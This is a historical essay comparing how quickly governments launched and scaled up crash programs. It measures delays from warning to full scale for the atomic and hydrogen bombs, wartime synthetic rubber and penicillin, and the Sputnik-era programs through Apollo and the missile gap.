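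Conant feared that dropping any method might cause a serious delay, and he thought Germany might be ahead. He also saw that the right budget depended on whether atomic bombs could decide the war, which nobody knew. If they could, there was practically no limit to what they were worth, but if they were only a useful extra, the program would be taking scientists and scarce materials away from better weapons. The program's leaders recommended pushing every method toward production.

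That November they decided to save more time by skipping pilot plants and going straight from research to full-sized factories. On December 1, 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. The shortcut caused trouble in December 1943, when maintenance problems shut down the first large electromagnetic unit. The second had similar faults.

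No one has measured how much time the parallel methods saved, and the answer depends on which method Bush would have chosen if he had backed only one. A program that relied on the centrifuge, which had received much of the early money for separation, would probably have had no enriched uranium by 1945. Gaseous diffusion was the MAUD Committee's choice and ranked first in an American review of November 1942, but its plant started 13 months after the electromagnetic plant made its first delivery. A program that relied only on the graphite pile might have been as fast as the actual one, because the bomb tested in July 1945 used plutonium.

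The parallel methods protected the project against choosing wrongly when nobody had a good way to choose. They did not speed up the route that worked, and may have slowed it a little by competing for workers and materials. The protection mattered again in July 1944, when Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had to abandon its simplest plutonium design. A uranium bomb was still on course while the scientists worked on a harder plutonium design. Groves had also revived a sixth method, liquid thermal diffusion, which the Uranium Committee had rejected in 1940. He ordered a plant in June 1944, and it was running by March 1945.

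### From Groves to Trinity

The Manhattan Project's staff peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the Army created the Manhattan District, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. The project had to hire many more people than that because turnover was high. Construction workers left at an average rate of 20% a month at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Wellerstein estimates that the project employed about 485,000 people in all by the end of the war.

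Monthly accounts from the official history, which a reader posted below Wellerstein's article, show spending of $2 million in January 1943 and $55 million that October. Monthly spending stayed above $70 million from April to December 1944, peaking at $111 million in August. By that measure, the program reached full scale about 20 months after the Manhattan Engineer District was created. But many workers were still building the plants, and the last main plant did not start until March 1945, which would make the scale-up lag 31 months.

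On July 16, 1945, scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test. This was 35 months after the creation of the Manhattan District and five years and nine months after Sachs saw Roosevelt.

### Germany: a warning and no program

Germany was warned first, in April 1939, when the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Ministry in Berlin that nuclear explosives might be far more powerful than any others. The Army took over uranium research that autumn. In June 1942, the month Roosevelt ordered the American plants, Werner Heisenberg and other physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years. Speer kept funding modest reactor research but did not order a full program. The German work never got beyond the laboratory, as Atomic Archive notes.

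This may not have been a mistake for Germany, whose leaders wanted weapons that could affect the current war and were short of materials and labor. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, so even a program as fast as the American one would have been too late. The Americans had little reliable intelligence about Germany's program until late in the war, and fear of a German bomb drove much of their haste. Evidently, a rival's program can make a government hurry even if that program hardly exists.

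### The Soviet Union: three years, then two weeks

Soviet spies obtained details of the British work in 1941, and in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American journals had suspiciously stopped publishing on fission. The warning had clearly reached the Soviet leadership by September 28, 1942, when Stalin's war cabinet ordered uranium research to resume. Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in early 1943, but it stayed small while the country was fighting for survival.

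Truman told Stalin on July 24, 1945, that the United States had a powerful new weapon. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6. On August 20 Stalin set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, with sweeping powers over people, factories and money. The launch lag was 14 days from Hiroshima but at least 35 months from the wartime warnings. The longer lag is almost the same as the American lag from Einstein's letter.

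The Soviets could act within two weeks because, as with Bush's committee and radar, much of the preparation was already done. Kurchatov had a laboratory, and spies had supplied the American plutonium design. Hiroshima had also shown that a bomb would work, which settled the question that had held Briggs and Conant back. Still, the first Soviet test came on August 29, 1949, four years after Stalin's order. That was 13 months longer than the Americans had needed from the creation of the Manhattan District. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium ore and build reactors and chemical plants, and the war had wrecked much of their industry. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet program employed about 600,000 people.

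### The hydrogen bomb: an order without a design

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley reported that a much bigger bomb might be possible, one that fused heavy hydrogen instead of splitting uranium. The government paid for some basic research but did not make the hydrogen bomb a priority. On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. In October the main scientific advisory committee on atomic energy, which Oppenheimer now chaired, recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, on moral and technical grounds. Truman overruled the committee on January 31, 1950, which was 130 days after he announced the Soviet test.

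This time Truman's order to develop the hydrogen bomb could take effect almost at once, because the Atomic Energy Commission already had Los Alamos, experienced weapons scientists and a large budget. But the design they were working on turned out to be impractical. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller reported a practical one in early 1951, more than a year after the order, and the first full test followed less than 20 months later, on November 1, 1952. The device tested needed a refrigeration plant and was no use as a weapon. Bombs that an aircraft could carry came only in 1954.

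In the table, the German case is censored, because the war ended before any full program had begun.

| | United States: atomic bomb | Germany | Soviet Union | United States: hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | October 11, 1939 (Einstein's letter); July 1941 (MAUD draft) | April 1939 | By September 28, 1942 | 1942 |
| Shock | December 7, 1941 (Pearl Harbor) | None | August 6, 1945 (Hiroshima) | September 23, 1949 (Soviet test announced) |
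| Launch decision | June 17, 1942 | None | August 20, 1945 | January 31, 1950 |
| Funded program | August 13, 1942 | None | August 20, 1945 | January 31, 1950 (existing organization) |
| First usable result | July 16, 1945 | None | August 29, 1949 | November 1, 1952 (test device); 1954 (usable bombs) |
| Full scale | April 1944 (spending) to March 1945 (last main plant) | None | June 1948 at the earliest (first production reactor) | December 1953 at the earliest (first new production reactor) |
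| Launch lag from warning | 34 months (letter); 13 months (MAUD) | More than 6 years | At least 35 months | More than 7 years |
| Launch lag from shock | 8 months | No shock | 14 days | 4 months |
| Scale-up lag | 20 to 31 months | None | At least 33 months | At least 46 months |

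## Synthetic rubber and penicillin, 1939–1945

By 1940, several countries knew how to make synthetic rubber. The Soviet Union had produced it on a large scale since about 1932, and by 1938 German companies were well advanced in using it for tires. American officials also had good reason to expect that a war with Japan would cut off natural rubber. Yet when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States had not started building any plants for synthetic rubber's main ingredient. Immature science therefore explains much less of this delay than of the delay in the atomic bomb program, because nobody knew how to build a bomb in 1940.

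### A danger that many people saw

Rubber was the largest American commodity import by value. Nearly all of it came from plantations in Southeast Asia, and about 70% went into tires. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) describes three ways to prepare for losing this supply: store more natural rubber, grow another rubber-bearing plant at home, or make rubber synthetically. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then a major, recommended growing another plant at home. He told the Army that an interruption of shipping would quickly cause an acute shortage. Rubber prices then collapsed in the Depression, and nobody acted on his report.

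The warning about synthetic rubber came from an oil company, Standard Oil of New Jersey. On January 12, 1939, its head of chemical research described three kinds of synthetic rubber to the Army and Navy Munitions Board, which planned industrial mobilization. Standard had a commercial interest in the material. It held a share in the patents for Buna S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tires, through a deal with the German chemical company IG Farben, and it wanted a market for its refinery by-products. But no other group had taken the initiative, according to *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee. When Standard asked the board for financial support that autumn, the board offered none.

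The German conquest of Western Europe in 1940 prompted a plan for making synthetic rubber. By July 17 a government committee wanted plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. It got this figure by asking companies how much capacity they would like to build and adding up the answers. The plan would have cost roughly $100 million, according to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, but the committee had no money of its own.

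### Jesse Jones and the lost year

Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman, controlled the money through the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government bank that could borrow and lend on a huge scale without asking Congress to approve each project. In November 1940 Jones opened a meeting by asking oil and tire executives what they could do for about $30 million. He later reduced this to $25 million, enough for about 40,000 tons of rubber a year. American Affairs finds no technical or military analysis behind the number.

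The companies sent in their proposals by January 15, 1941. In February Jones canceled the program, saying he would not spend public money on expensive plants except in an extraordinary emergency. His deputy, William Clayton, had calculated that the country had enough rubber in sight for three years. Field thinks this could be true only on the most extraordinary assumptions. The government's reserve at the end of 1940 was about 290,000 long tons (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), less than five months' supply at the 1941 rate of use.

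After the companies protested, the RFC offered them four demonstration plants in March, each with a capacity of 2,500 tons a year. The offer included nothing for butadiene, the ingredient everyone expected to be hardest to obtain. The companies appealed to the new Office of Production Management, and on May 9 its head, William Knudsen, told Jones to build 40,000 tons of capacity at once and be ready to expand to 100,000 or 200,000. Jones agreed. Yet in September his rubber agency ordered Standard to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Standard continued the work at its own expense.

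Jones was also slow to buy natural rubber. He set a maximum price of 18.5 cents a pound and would not pay to send rubber by rail from San Francisco, so ships had to take it through the Panama Canal to New York, which delayed their return to Asia for more. Jones later argued that higher bids would have encouraged growers to hold back their stocks until prices rose further. Field replies that Jones could have threatened them with synthetic rubber, as Jones recognized in a letter to Roosevelt.

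Roosevelt shares some of the responsibility. He approved the $25 million limit, though accounts differ on whether he or Jones wanted the program kept that small. Jones also had reasons to be uncertain, since no American company had made synthetic rubber in quantity and the companies asking for public money stood to profit from it. A small program in early 1941 would have cheaply resolved some of those uncertainties. It would not have produced enough rubber for a war, but engineers could have learned which butadiene processes worked before they had to build them at full size.

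### Why butadiene was the bottleneck

The government's version of Buna S was called GR-S. Factories made it by linking butadiene and styrene, in a ratio of about three to one, into long, flexible chains. Companies already sold styrene, and the linking step caused few problems. But butadiene, a gas, had no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to divert.

A butadiene molecule has four carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. Standard wanted to make it from butylene, a refinery by-product that already has four carbons, by removing two hydrogens:

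C₄H₈ → C₄H₆ + H₂

The alternative was to join two molecules of ordinary alcohol, which have two carbons each, and remove water and hydrogen. The overall reaction is:

2 C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2 H₂O + H₂

The petroleum route was likely to be cheaper in peacetime because its raw material cost less. But the plants were complicated and needed large amounts of scarce equipment and materials, such as pumps, heat exchangers and stainless steel, and Standard's process had never run on a commercial scale. Refineries also needed butylene for the 100-octane fuel that military aircraft used. Alcohol plants were simpler, and Russian and Polish factories had used alcohol processes for years. The United States also had a large grain surplus and distilleries that could turn it into alcohol.

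Officials nevertheless planned to get almost all their butadiene from petroleum. In April 1942 they assigned alcohol only 40,000 tons of a program of about 700,000 tons. They said that alcohol was scarce, but in early May, while a Senate committee led by Guy Gillette of Iowa was investigating, the War Production Board discovered that the country could make 540 million gallons a year instead of 280 million. The government then assigned 220,000 tons to alcohol. At Standard's estimate of about 2.2 pounds of butadiene per gallon, this would have taken about 200 million gallons of alcohol, which was most of the supply under the old figure but well under half of it under the new one.

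Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." Solo blames a wider lack of technical competence. The RFC relied on one part-time technical adviser and on company committees, whose engineers tended to favor their own firms' processes. In February 1942, the Soviet government offered to send experts and blueprints, but the adviser shelved it.

### Targets rise, and Baruch freezes the design

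On January 12, 1942, five weeks after Pearl Harbor, the government announced a target of 400,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. Japan took Singapore in February and soon controlled the sources of 97% of America's natural rubber. By March the target was approaching 700,000 tons. Jones told senators that he had repeatedly suggested increases and that the War Production Board had approved them.

In July Congress voted to create an independent agency that would make rubber from farm alcohol. Roosevelt vetoed the bill on August 6 and appointed a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch, with James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of MIT. This Rubber Survey Committee reported on September 10 that the war effort and the domestic economy would both collapse without a large new supply of rubber. It condemned the RFC's administration and recommended putting one official in charge, raising the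 GR-S target from 705,000 to 845,000 tons, and building more alcohol plants near the grain-producing states. A week later Roosevelt created the post of Rubber Director and gave it to William Jeffers, a railroad president.

Baruch's committee kept the program's design because it judged that the planned processes would eventually work and that changing them so late would cause more delay. This stopped the arguments between rival inventors, but it committed the country to many petroleum plants that could not be ready in 1943, when the committee expected rubber to be scarcest.

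The first butadiene plant was not complete until April 1943. All three large alcohol plants opened that year, but the three largest petroleum-based plants started only in 1944. By Field's count, alcohol plants made 76% of the butadiene produced through June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings (321,370 of 425,360 long tons). Four petroleum plants of the type Standard favored made 64,570 long tons.

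The alcohol plants eventually ran at up to 213% of their rated capacity, while a Phillips plant that used butane from natural gas never exceeded 60% in 1944. Aviation fuel took priority over rubber for butylene, equipment and workers. Solo calculates that with the alcohol plants running as they did in August 1944, about 163,000 tons of other capacity would have been enough to match output in the best year of the war. The government built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. The calculation assumes that the alcohol plants could have kept up that pace for a year and that distillers could have supplied them, but even under a much less generous assumption, a good deal of the capacity would have been unneeded.

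### Was it a miracle?

The usual account is much more flattering. During the war, Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* credited the experts with doing ten years of development in two. American Affairs ranks the program among the most successful American industrial policies and argues that the Allied war effort would have stalled by 1944 without it. It counts 51 plants, built for about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project. *World War II*, a retrospective by the US standards agency NIST, puts spending on rubber as high as spending on the atomic bomb. Both comparisons can be right because the first covers only construction. The plants cost about $700 million to build and, by Field's estimate, about $1.46 billion to run for two years.

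The United States made only about 230 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, but by 1945 it was making enough butadiene for about 725,000 long tons of GR-S. (American Affairs gives over a million tons for all synthetic rubber in 1945, which is hard to reconcile with the butadiene figure.) The program still missed its most important target. Its plants delivered 181,470 tons of GR-S in 1943, though the RFC's rubber agency had promised 400,000 and Baruch's committee had asked for 450,000.

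The rubber shortage continued even as the supply of synthetic rubber grew, because manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product, and large truck and aircraft tires needed natural rubber alone. Baruch's committee had been told to expect a natural rubber requirement of 10% or less, but the actual share at the end of the war was about 30%. In the first half of 1944, unused stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled while natural rubber ran low.

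Field goes further and argues that the shortage made an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible. He estimates that an invasion would have required about 222,000 more long tons of rubber, the difference between American consumption in 1943 and 1944. Even if the Army had used the entire natural rubber stockpile, it would have been about 83,000 tons short. The estimate is rough because consumption in 1944 also rose for other reasons, and planners might have cut civilian use further. The Allies were also short of landing craft, so more rubber alone would not have made the invasion possible. Still, it was fortunate that the Army did not need the promised rubber in 1943.

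The favorable account, in American Affairs, is strongest on the period after January 1942, when companies built a new industry in two to three years. Field is right about the three years before that, and American Affairs largely supports him, since it also describes the canceled plans and the confusion over who was in charge. The two accounts differ more sharply on whether the country needed the plants at all.

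### The cheaper insurance

Field estimates that stockpiling natural rubber instead of making synthetic rubber would have saved $1.38 billion and given manufacturers a better material. American plants made about 3 billion pounds (1.34 million long tons) of synthetic rubber during the war, and building and running them cost about $2.16 billion. The same weight of natural rubber would have cost $780 million, made up of $600 million for the rubber, at 20 cents a pound, and $180 million for storage.

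Even if the price had risen to 30 cents a pound, the extra rubber and its storage would have cost $1.08 billion, half as much as the synthetic program, although the higher price would also have applied to ordinary imports. It is less certain that anyone could have produced and shipped so much rubber in time. Buying it all in 1940 and 1941 would have meant importing an extra 670,000 long tons a year, when total imports in 1941 were just over a million. Field notes that the plantations had substantial spare capacity, but ships were scarce and the growers' cartel limited exports. Spreading the purchase over more years would have made shipping easier, but natural rubber keeps for only three to five years.

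Field's stockpile would also have taken unusual foresight. The actual stockpile peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942, so Field's version would have reached almost 2 million. The official target in June 1941 was 1.2 million, which seems a fairer test of what officials could have done with the information they had. Meeting it would have replaced about 42% of the wartime synthetic output. Field's comparison also leaves out the value of the permanent industry that the synthetic program created.

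The other alternative was guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Eisenhower had proposed government support for 400,000 acres, enough for about 71,400 long tons a year. Field imagines farmers planting 100,000 acres a year from 1935 and harvesting a quarter of the total each year from 1939. This would have produced 428,400 long tons by 1945, about a third of the synthetic output. To do without synthetic rubber, the government would still have needed to stockpile more than 900,000 extra tons of imported rubber.

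This plan would have needed even more foresight, because guayule takes four years to mature and Congress would have had to pay for it during the Depression, when imported rubber was cheap. It also depends on the yields Eisenhower expected holding up on a much larger area. Field doesn't give a full cost, but expects guayule would have cost more than imports. Congress provided $45 million for a guayule program in March 1942, three weeks after Singapore fell. By then it was too late, and farmers eventually plowed under most of the crop.

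Field's most convincing alternative, starting the butadiene plants in 1941 and basing them on alcohol, is also the least ambitious. It requires no prediction in 1935 and no extra shipping, and the plants the government later built showed that the method worked.

### Penicillin: a product without a production method

Penicillin also took about two years to get a large program, but its production method was a real obstacle. Howard Florey's team at Oxford had shown that the drug could fight bacterial infections, but could make only tiny amounts. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley reached New York on July 2, 1941, to look for help. Roosevelt had created OSRD, with its Committee on Medical Research, four days earlier. As Gross and Sampat note, the committee had about a tenth of the weapons side's budget but helped support penicillin's mass production.

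American drug companies hesitated to make penicillin because the mold produced very little of it and was easily spoiled by other microbes. Chemists might also soon find a way to synthesize the drug, which would make fermentation plants worthless. Scientists at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. Their results helped persuade several companies to commit in December 1941. The Peoria laboratory had also developed a way to make butadiene from grain, but the rubber program never properly evaluated it.

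In March 1942, doctors in Connecticut used about half the country's supply of penicillin on a single patient, who recovered. The War Production Board took charge of expanding production in 1943. It chose about twenty companies and gave them priority for building materials, while the government paid for some plants and offered tax relief on others. Companies learned to grow the mold in deep, aerated tanks instead of on the surface of liquid in thousands of bottles. Pfizer opened a large deep-tank plant in Brooklyn in March 1944.

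Commonly quoted figures for penicillin output in 1943 range from 400 million to 21 billion units, but the smaller one covers only January to May. Output averaged 80 million units a month over those five months and 1.75 billion a month over the whole year. Output in 1942 was negligible by comparison. The monthly average rose to about 139 billion units in 1944 and 570 billion in 1945.

### Dates and lags

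For rubber, January 12, 1942, is the best date for a funded program, because the 40,000 tons approved in May 1941 would have met only about 5% of the country's annual needs. Standard's research chief had told officials in 1941 that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months, which proved more accurate than the RFC's forecast of 18. For penicillin, the lags are approximate because companies and government agencies expanded production in stages.

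| | Synthetic rubber | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | January 12, 1939 (Standard Oil briefs the Munitions Board) | July 2, 1941 (Florey arrives) |
| Shock | December 7, 1941 (Pearl Harbor) | December 7, 1941 (Pearl Harbor) |
| Launch decision | May 1941 (40,000 tons); January 1942 (400,000 tons) | December 1941 (companies commit); 1943 (government expansion) |
| Funded program | January 12, 1942 | About mid-1943 |
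| First usable result | 1942 (small amounts); from April 1943 in quantity | March 1942 (first American patient saved) |
| Full scale | 1944 | March 1944 (Pfizer's plant) to mid-1945 (near-peak output) |
| Launch lag from warning | 36 months (28 to the 40,000-ton program) | About 24 months |
| Launch lag from shock | 5 weeks | About 19 months |
| Scale-up lag | 24 to 35 months | About 8 to 24 months |

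## Sputnik, NASA and Apollo, 1957–1969

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It weighed 184 pounds and did little except send radio signals. But a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Over the next year the US government set up several new programs, and after a second shock in 1961 it committed to landing people on the Moon. Unlike the rubber program, which followed Japan's attack, these programs began without an attack on the United States, so they show how fast a government moves when it is only worried and embarrassed.

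### A satellite in 119 days

The United States already had a satellite program. In May 1955 Donald Quarles, the Pentagon's head of research, told President Eisenhower that the first country to orbit a satellite would gain considerable prestige. That July the White House announced plans to launch one for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958. The Army wanted to launch by September 1956 using missile parts it already had, according to the U.S. Army's *Celebrating 65 Years of the Army in space* (2023). The Defense Department instead chose Vanguard, a more ambitious Navy design.

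Vanguard never had the priority of a crash program, though the Army's account calls it "basically a crash program". Six days after Sputnik, Quarles reminded the National Security Council (1957), the president's main forum for defense and foreign policy, that the satellite was not supposed to interfere with ballistic missile work.

The Army's rocket engineers, led by Wernher von Braun, kept developing their rejected launcher by using it to test nose cones for another missile. The launcher first flew in September 1956, and the engineers kept spare hardware ready in storage, according to NASA's *Story of Explorer 1*. On the evening of Sputnik's launch, von Braun was at a reception for Neil McElroy, who was about to become Secretary of Defense. He promised McElroy a satellite 60 days after a go-ahead, but his commander, John Medaris, changed that to 90 days.

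Four days later Eisenhower told the outgoing secretary to have the Army's rocket prepared, but the engineers got their formal go-ahead only on November 8. By then the Soviets had launched a second satellite, carrying a dog. NASA writes that Vanguard's failure also forced the Pentagon to turn to the Army, but Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on December 6, four weeks after the go-ahead. The Army's satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit on January 31, 1958. The government took 35 days after Sputnik to give the go-ahead, and the engineers took another 84 days to launch. They could launch that quickly only because they had already built and flown the rocket.

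### New agencies from old parts

James Killian, the president of MIT, told senators in June 1956 that new weapons no longer fit the traditional roles of the Army, Navy and Air Force. After Sputnik, Eisenhower made him his science adviser, and McElroy looked for a way to stop the three services from running competing space programs. Some scientists suggested another Manhattan Project, which McElroy thought infeasible in peacetime. On November 20 he told Congress that he would put satellite and missile-defense research under one new agency, which became the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

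The services fought the plan because developing a new weapon gave a service a better chance of being allowed to operate it. While McElroy was in Europe, the Air Force set up its own space directorate, which he made it withdraw. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, questioned whether McElroy could create such an agency without a new law. DARPA's *ARPA is born* dates McElroy's founding order to February 7, 1958. Congress approved the money and the legal authority the following week. The plan had become public 47 days after Sputnik, and the agency was founded 79 days after that.

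ARPA started with $520 million, some of it transferred from existing programs. It launched a communications satellite in December 1958, but by then it had begun to lose its space work to NASA, another new agency. Its budget later fell to $186 million.

That agency was the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April 1958 and signed it on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1. NASA's *65 Years Ago* describes how about 8,000 employees of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research agency founded in 1915, went home on September 30 and came back the next morning as NASA staff. They brought a budget of $100 million. By the end of the year, transfers from the armed forces had raised the total to more than $330 million.

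NASA could start quickly on Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, because engineers at a laboratory of its predecessor agency had studied the problem since 1952. NASA formally set up the Mercury team on November 5, and the team finished its specifications for the capsule nine days later.

Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which funded schools and universities, on September 2, 1958, eleven months after Sputnik. For the first year, Congress authorized $47.5 million for student loans and $75 million for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The law was the first major federal move into school curricula since 1917. But it wasn't a crash program, since nobody had to deliver a specific result and the students would take years to graduate.

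Funding grew more slowly than the number of agencies. The government's budget for military, nuclear and space research was still under $5 billion in 1959. It passed $13 billion in 1964, about twice what the late-1950s trend would have produced. In the first year after Sputnik, the government mostly reorganized people and projects it already had. Most of the extra money came later, and a large part of it went to Apollo.

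### Why Eisenhower held back

Eisenhower chose not to ask for a much bigger space program in October 1957. He told the National Security Council on October 10 that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. Sputnik had not surprised him, because intelligence officials had estimated in November 1956 that the Soviets could launch a satellite from late 1957. He did not think the United States could set up a vast research program in fields it knew nothing about and then try to beat the Soviets in every one. He cared more about having a military posture the Soviets would respect.

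Eisenhower also saw an advantage in Sputnik that he could not easily explain in public. The satellite had flown over almost every country without protest, which set a useful precedent for American spy satellites. According to *One Small Ball in the Air*, a history of the weeks after the launch, Quarles said after talking to Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

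Eisenhower (1957) told reporters in *The President's News Conference* that satellites and missiles were "related only indirectly". This was true of the American program, which used separate rockets for the two, but misleading about the Soviet one. The next day, CIA director Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that the Soviets had combined their satellite and missile work, which helped explain their speed.

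The best case against Eisenhower was about prestige. At the same meeting, Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, warned that one defeat might be bearable but repeated defeats would do tremendous damage. He suggested that the United States plan to be first with a crewed satellite or a trip to the Moon. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, reported that even the firmest allies wanted reassurance. In the Senate, Lyndon Johnson and others accused the administration of lacking urgency.

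Later intelligence confirmed Eisenhower's view that the military balance had hardly changed. But he misjudged the public reaction. He wrote in his memoirs that its intensity had surprised him more than anything else about Sputnik. His restraint also left the Soviets with a good chance of putting the first person in space.

### Gagarin and the choice of the Moon

On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. John F. Kennedy had been president for less than three months, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On April 20, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space program promised dramatic results and was one "in which we could win".

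Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, wrote in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that the United States had no chance of being first with a space laboratory for several people, because Soviet flights had already shown the necessary capability. With a determined effort, it might be first to send people around the Moon. It had a better chance of being first to land them there, because a landing needed a far bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would matter less. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, wrote on April 28 that the United States might land people on the Moon by 1966 or 1967.

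On May 25, 1961, 43 days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. NASA had by then put one astronaut into space, for 15 minutes. Kennedy requested an extra $531 million for space in the coming fiscal year and expected to need another $7–9 billion over five years. In August Congress gave NASA about $1.7 billion for the year, up from just under $1 billion. Apollo therefore had funding on the scale it needed about four months after Gagarin's flight and 46 months after Sputnik.

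### Paying first and choosing the method later

When Congress voted the money, NASA was still choosing among three ways to reach the Moon's surface. One enormous rocket could send a whole spacecraft straight there and back. Several smaller rockets could launch the parts of a spacecraft, which astronauts would join together in Earth orbit. Or, in a plan called lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship could circle the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander and then flew back up to meet it.

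The third plan needed much less fuel. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total change in speed of about 4 kilometers per second, and the lander's engines expelled gas at about 3 kilometers per second. The ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass is e raised to the first speed divided by the second:

e^(4/3) ≈ 3.8

Every ton that makes the round trip from lunar orbit to the surface needs about 2.8 tons of fuel, not counting tanks and engines. With lunar-orbit rendezvous, the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stay in orbit. NASA could then fly the whole mission with a single Saturn V, a much smaller rocket than a direct landing would have needed.

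Critics objected that the plan was unsafe. Nobody had ever joined two spacecraft in orbit, and if the astronauts failed to do it near the Moon, they would die there. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, campaigned for the plan anyway. NASA announced in July 1962 that it had chosen the plan, more than 13 months after Kennedy's speech.

The wait did not stop other work, because every plan needed a crew capsule, launch facilities and powerful engines. In December 1958, NASA had chosen a company to develop the F-1, the engine that later powered the Saturn V. NASA was in a better position than Truman had been when he ordered the hydrogen bomb, because the designs it was choosing between would probably all have worked. Kennedy could set a deadline because the program required very difficult engineering but did not depend on a new scientific discovery.

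NASA's total spending reached $5.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 1965, 86% of the peak of $5.9 billion a year later. By that measure, Apollo took about three to four years to reach full scale. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the moon on July 20, 1969, after eight years of work (JFK Library, 2020). The landing came two to three years later than Johnson had thought possible, but it met Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade. The program cost about $25 billion.

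### Was Apollo a delayed effect of Sputnik?

Apollo can be seen as the full-sized response to Sputnik, almost four years late. Without Sputnik, Kennedy would probably have had no civilian space agency to consult and no large engine already in development. Johnson, who organized the answer to Kennedy's question in eight days, had made space one of his main political causes after Sputnik.

For more than three years after Sputnik, no president would pay for a Moon landing. In December 1960 Eisenhower's advisers estimated that one would cost $26–38 billion, and he turned it down. Kennedy took office without a plan to reverse that decision. Logsdon, in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, finds that the new administration gave ambiguous signals about whether NASA should even keep running a large program. In March 1961 Kennedy approved more money for big rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo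 spacecraft. According to DPLA's *International Politics*, a landing was widely considered too expensive before Gagarin's flight.

Sputnik therefore made Apollo possible but was not enough to start it. Had Gagarin's flight failed, or had an American gone first, Kennedy might well have continued with a smaller program. The four-month lag after Gagarin's flight is a good guide to how fast a government can fund a program once an agency has studied the options, but not to how fast it can respond to a first shock, when that agency may not exist. The 46-month lag after Sputnik overstates the time needed, because for most of that period nobody in power was trying to launch a Moon program.

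### The missile gap

Sputnik also added urgency to a military buildup that rested partly on a false estimate. In April 1957, six months before the launch, the National Security Council had asked for a study of how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The Security Resources Panel (1957) issued the study in secret on November 7. The study, known as the Gaither report after the panel's first head, warned that the danger might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground.

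The panel wanted the first operational force of American ICBMs to have 600 missiles instead of 80, and the medium-range force to have 240 instead of 60. It estimated that its most important measures would cost $19 billion over five years and that others, including fallout shelters, would cost another $25 billion. The whole defense budget was then $38 billion a year. The panel admitted having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities but warned that failing to act at once would pose an unacceptable risk.

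Eisenhower did not adopt the whole plan. In January 1958 his council asked for further reports on missile defense, nuclear forces and shelters, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But the government did speed up work on three long-range missiles, and it put two rival medium-range missiles into production instead of choosing between them. It also dispersed its bombers and put them on alert.

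In early 1960 the official forecast was that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Intelligence agencies disagreed, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* from later that year gave three projections. Under the largest, the Soviets could be confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo. Spy planes might have settled the question, but Eisenhower stopped sending them over the Soviet Union after the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960. A few months later the first Corona spy satellites took over the search, as the writer John D. Gresham recounts.

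Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets were ahead, but estimates of Soviet missile strength fell quickly in 1961. The June estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, which a September 6 memo in the Office of the Historian's collection described as probably too high. Later that month, intelligence officials cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defense research institute, later put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, against about forty American ones.

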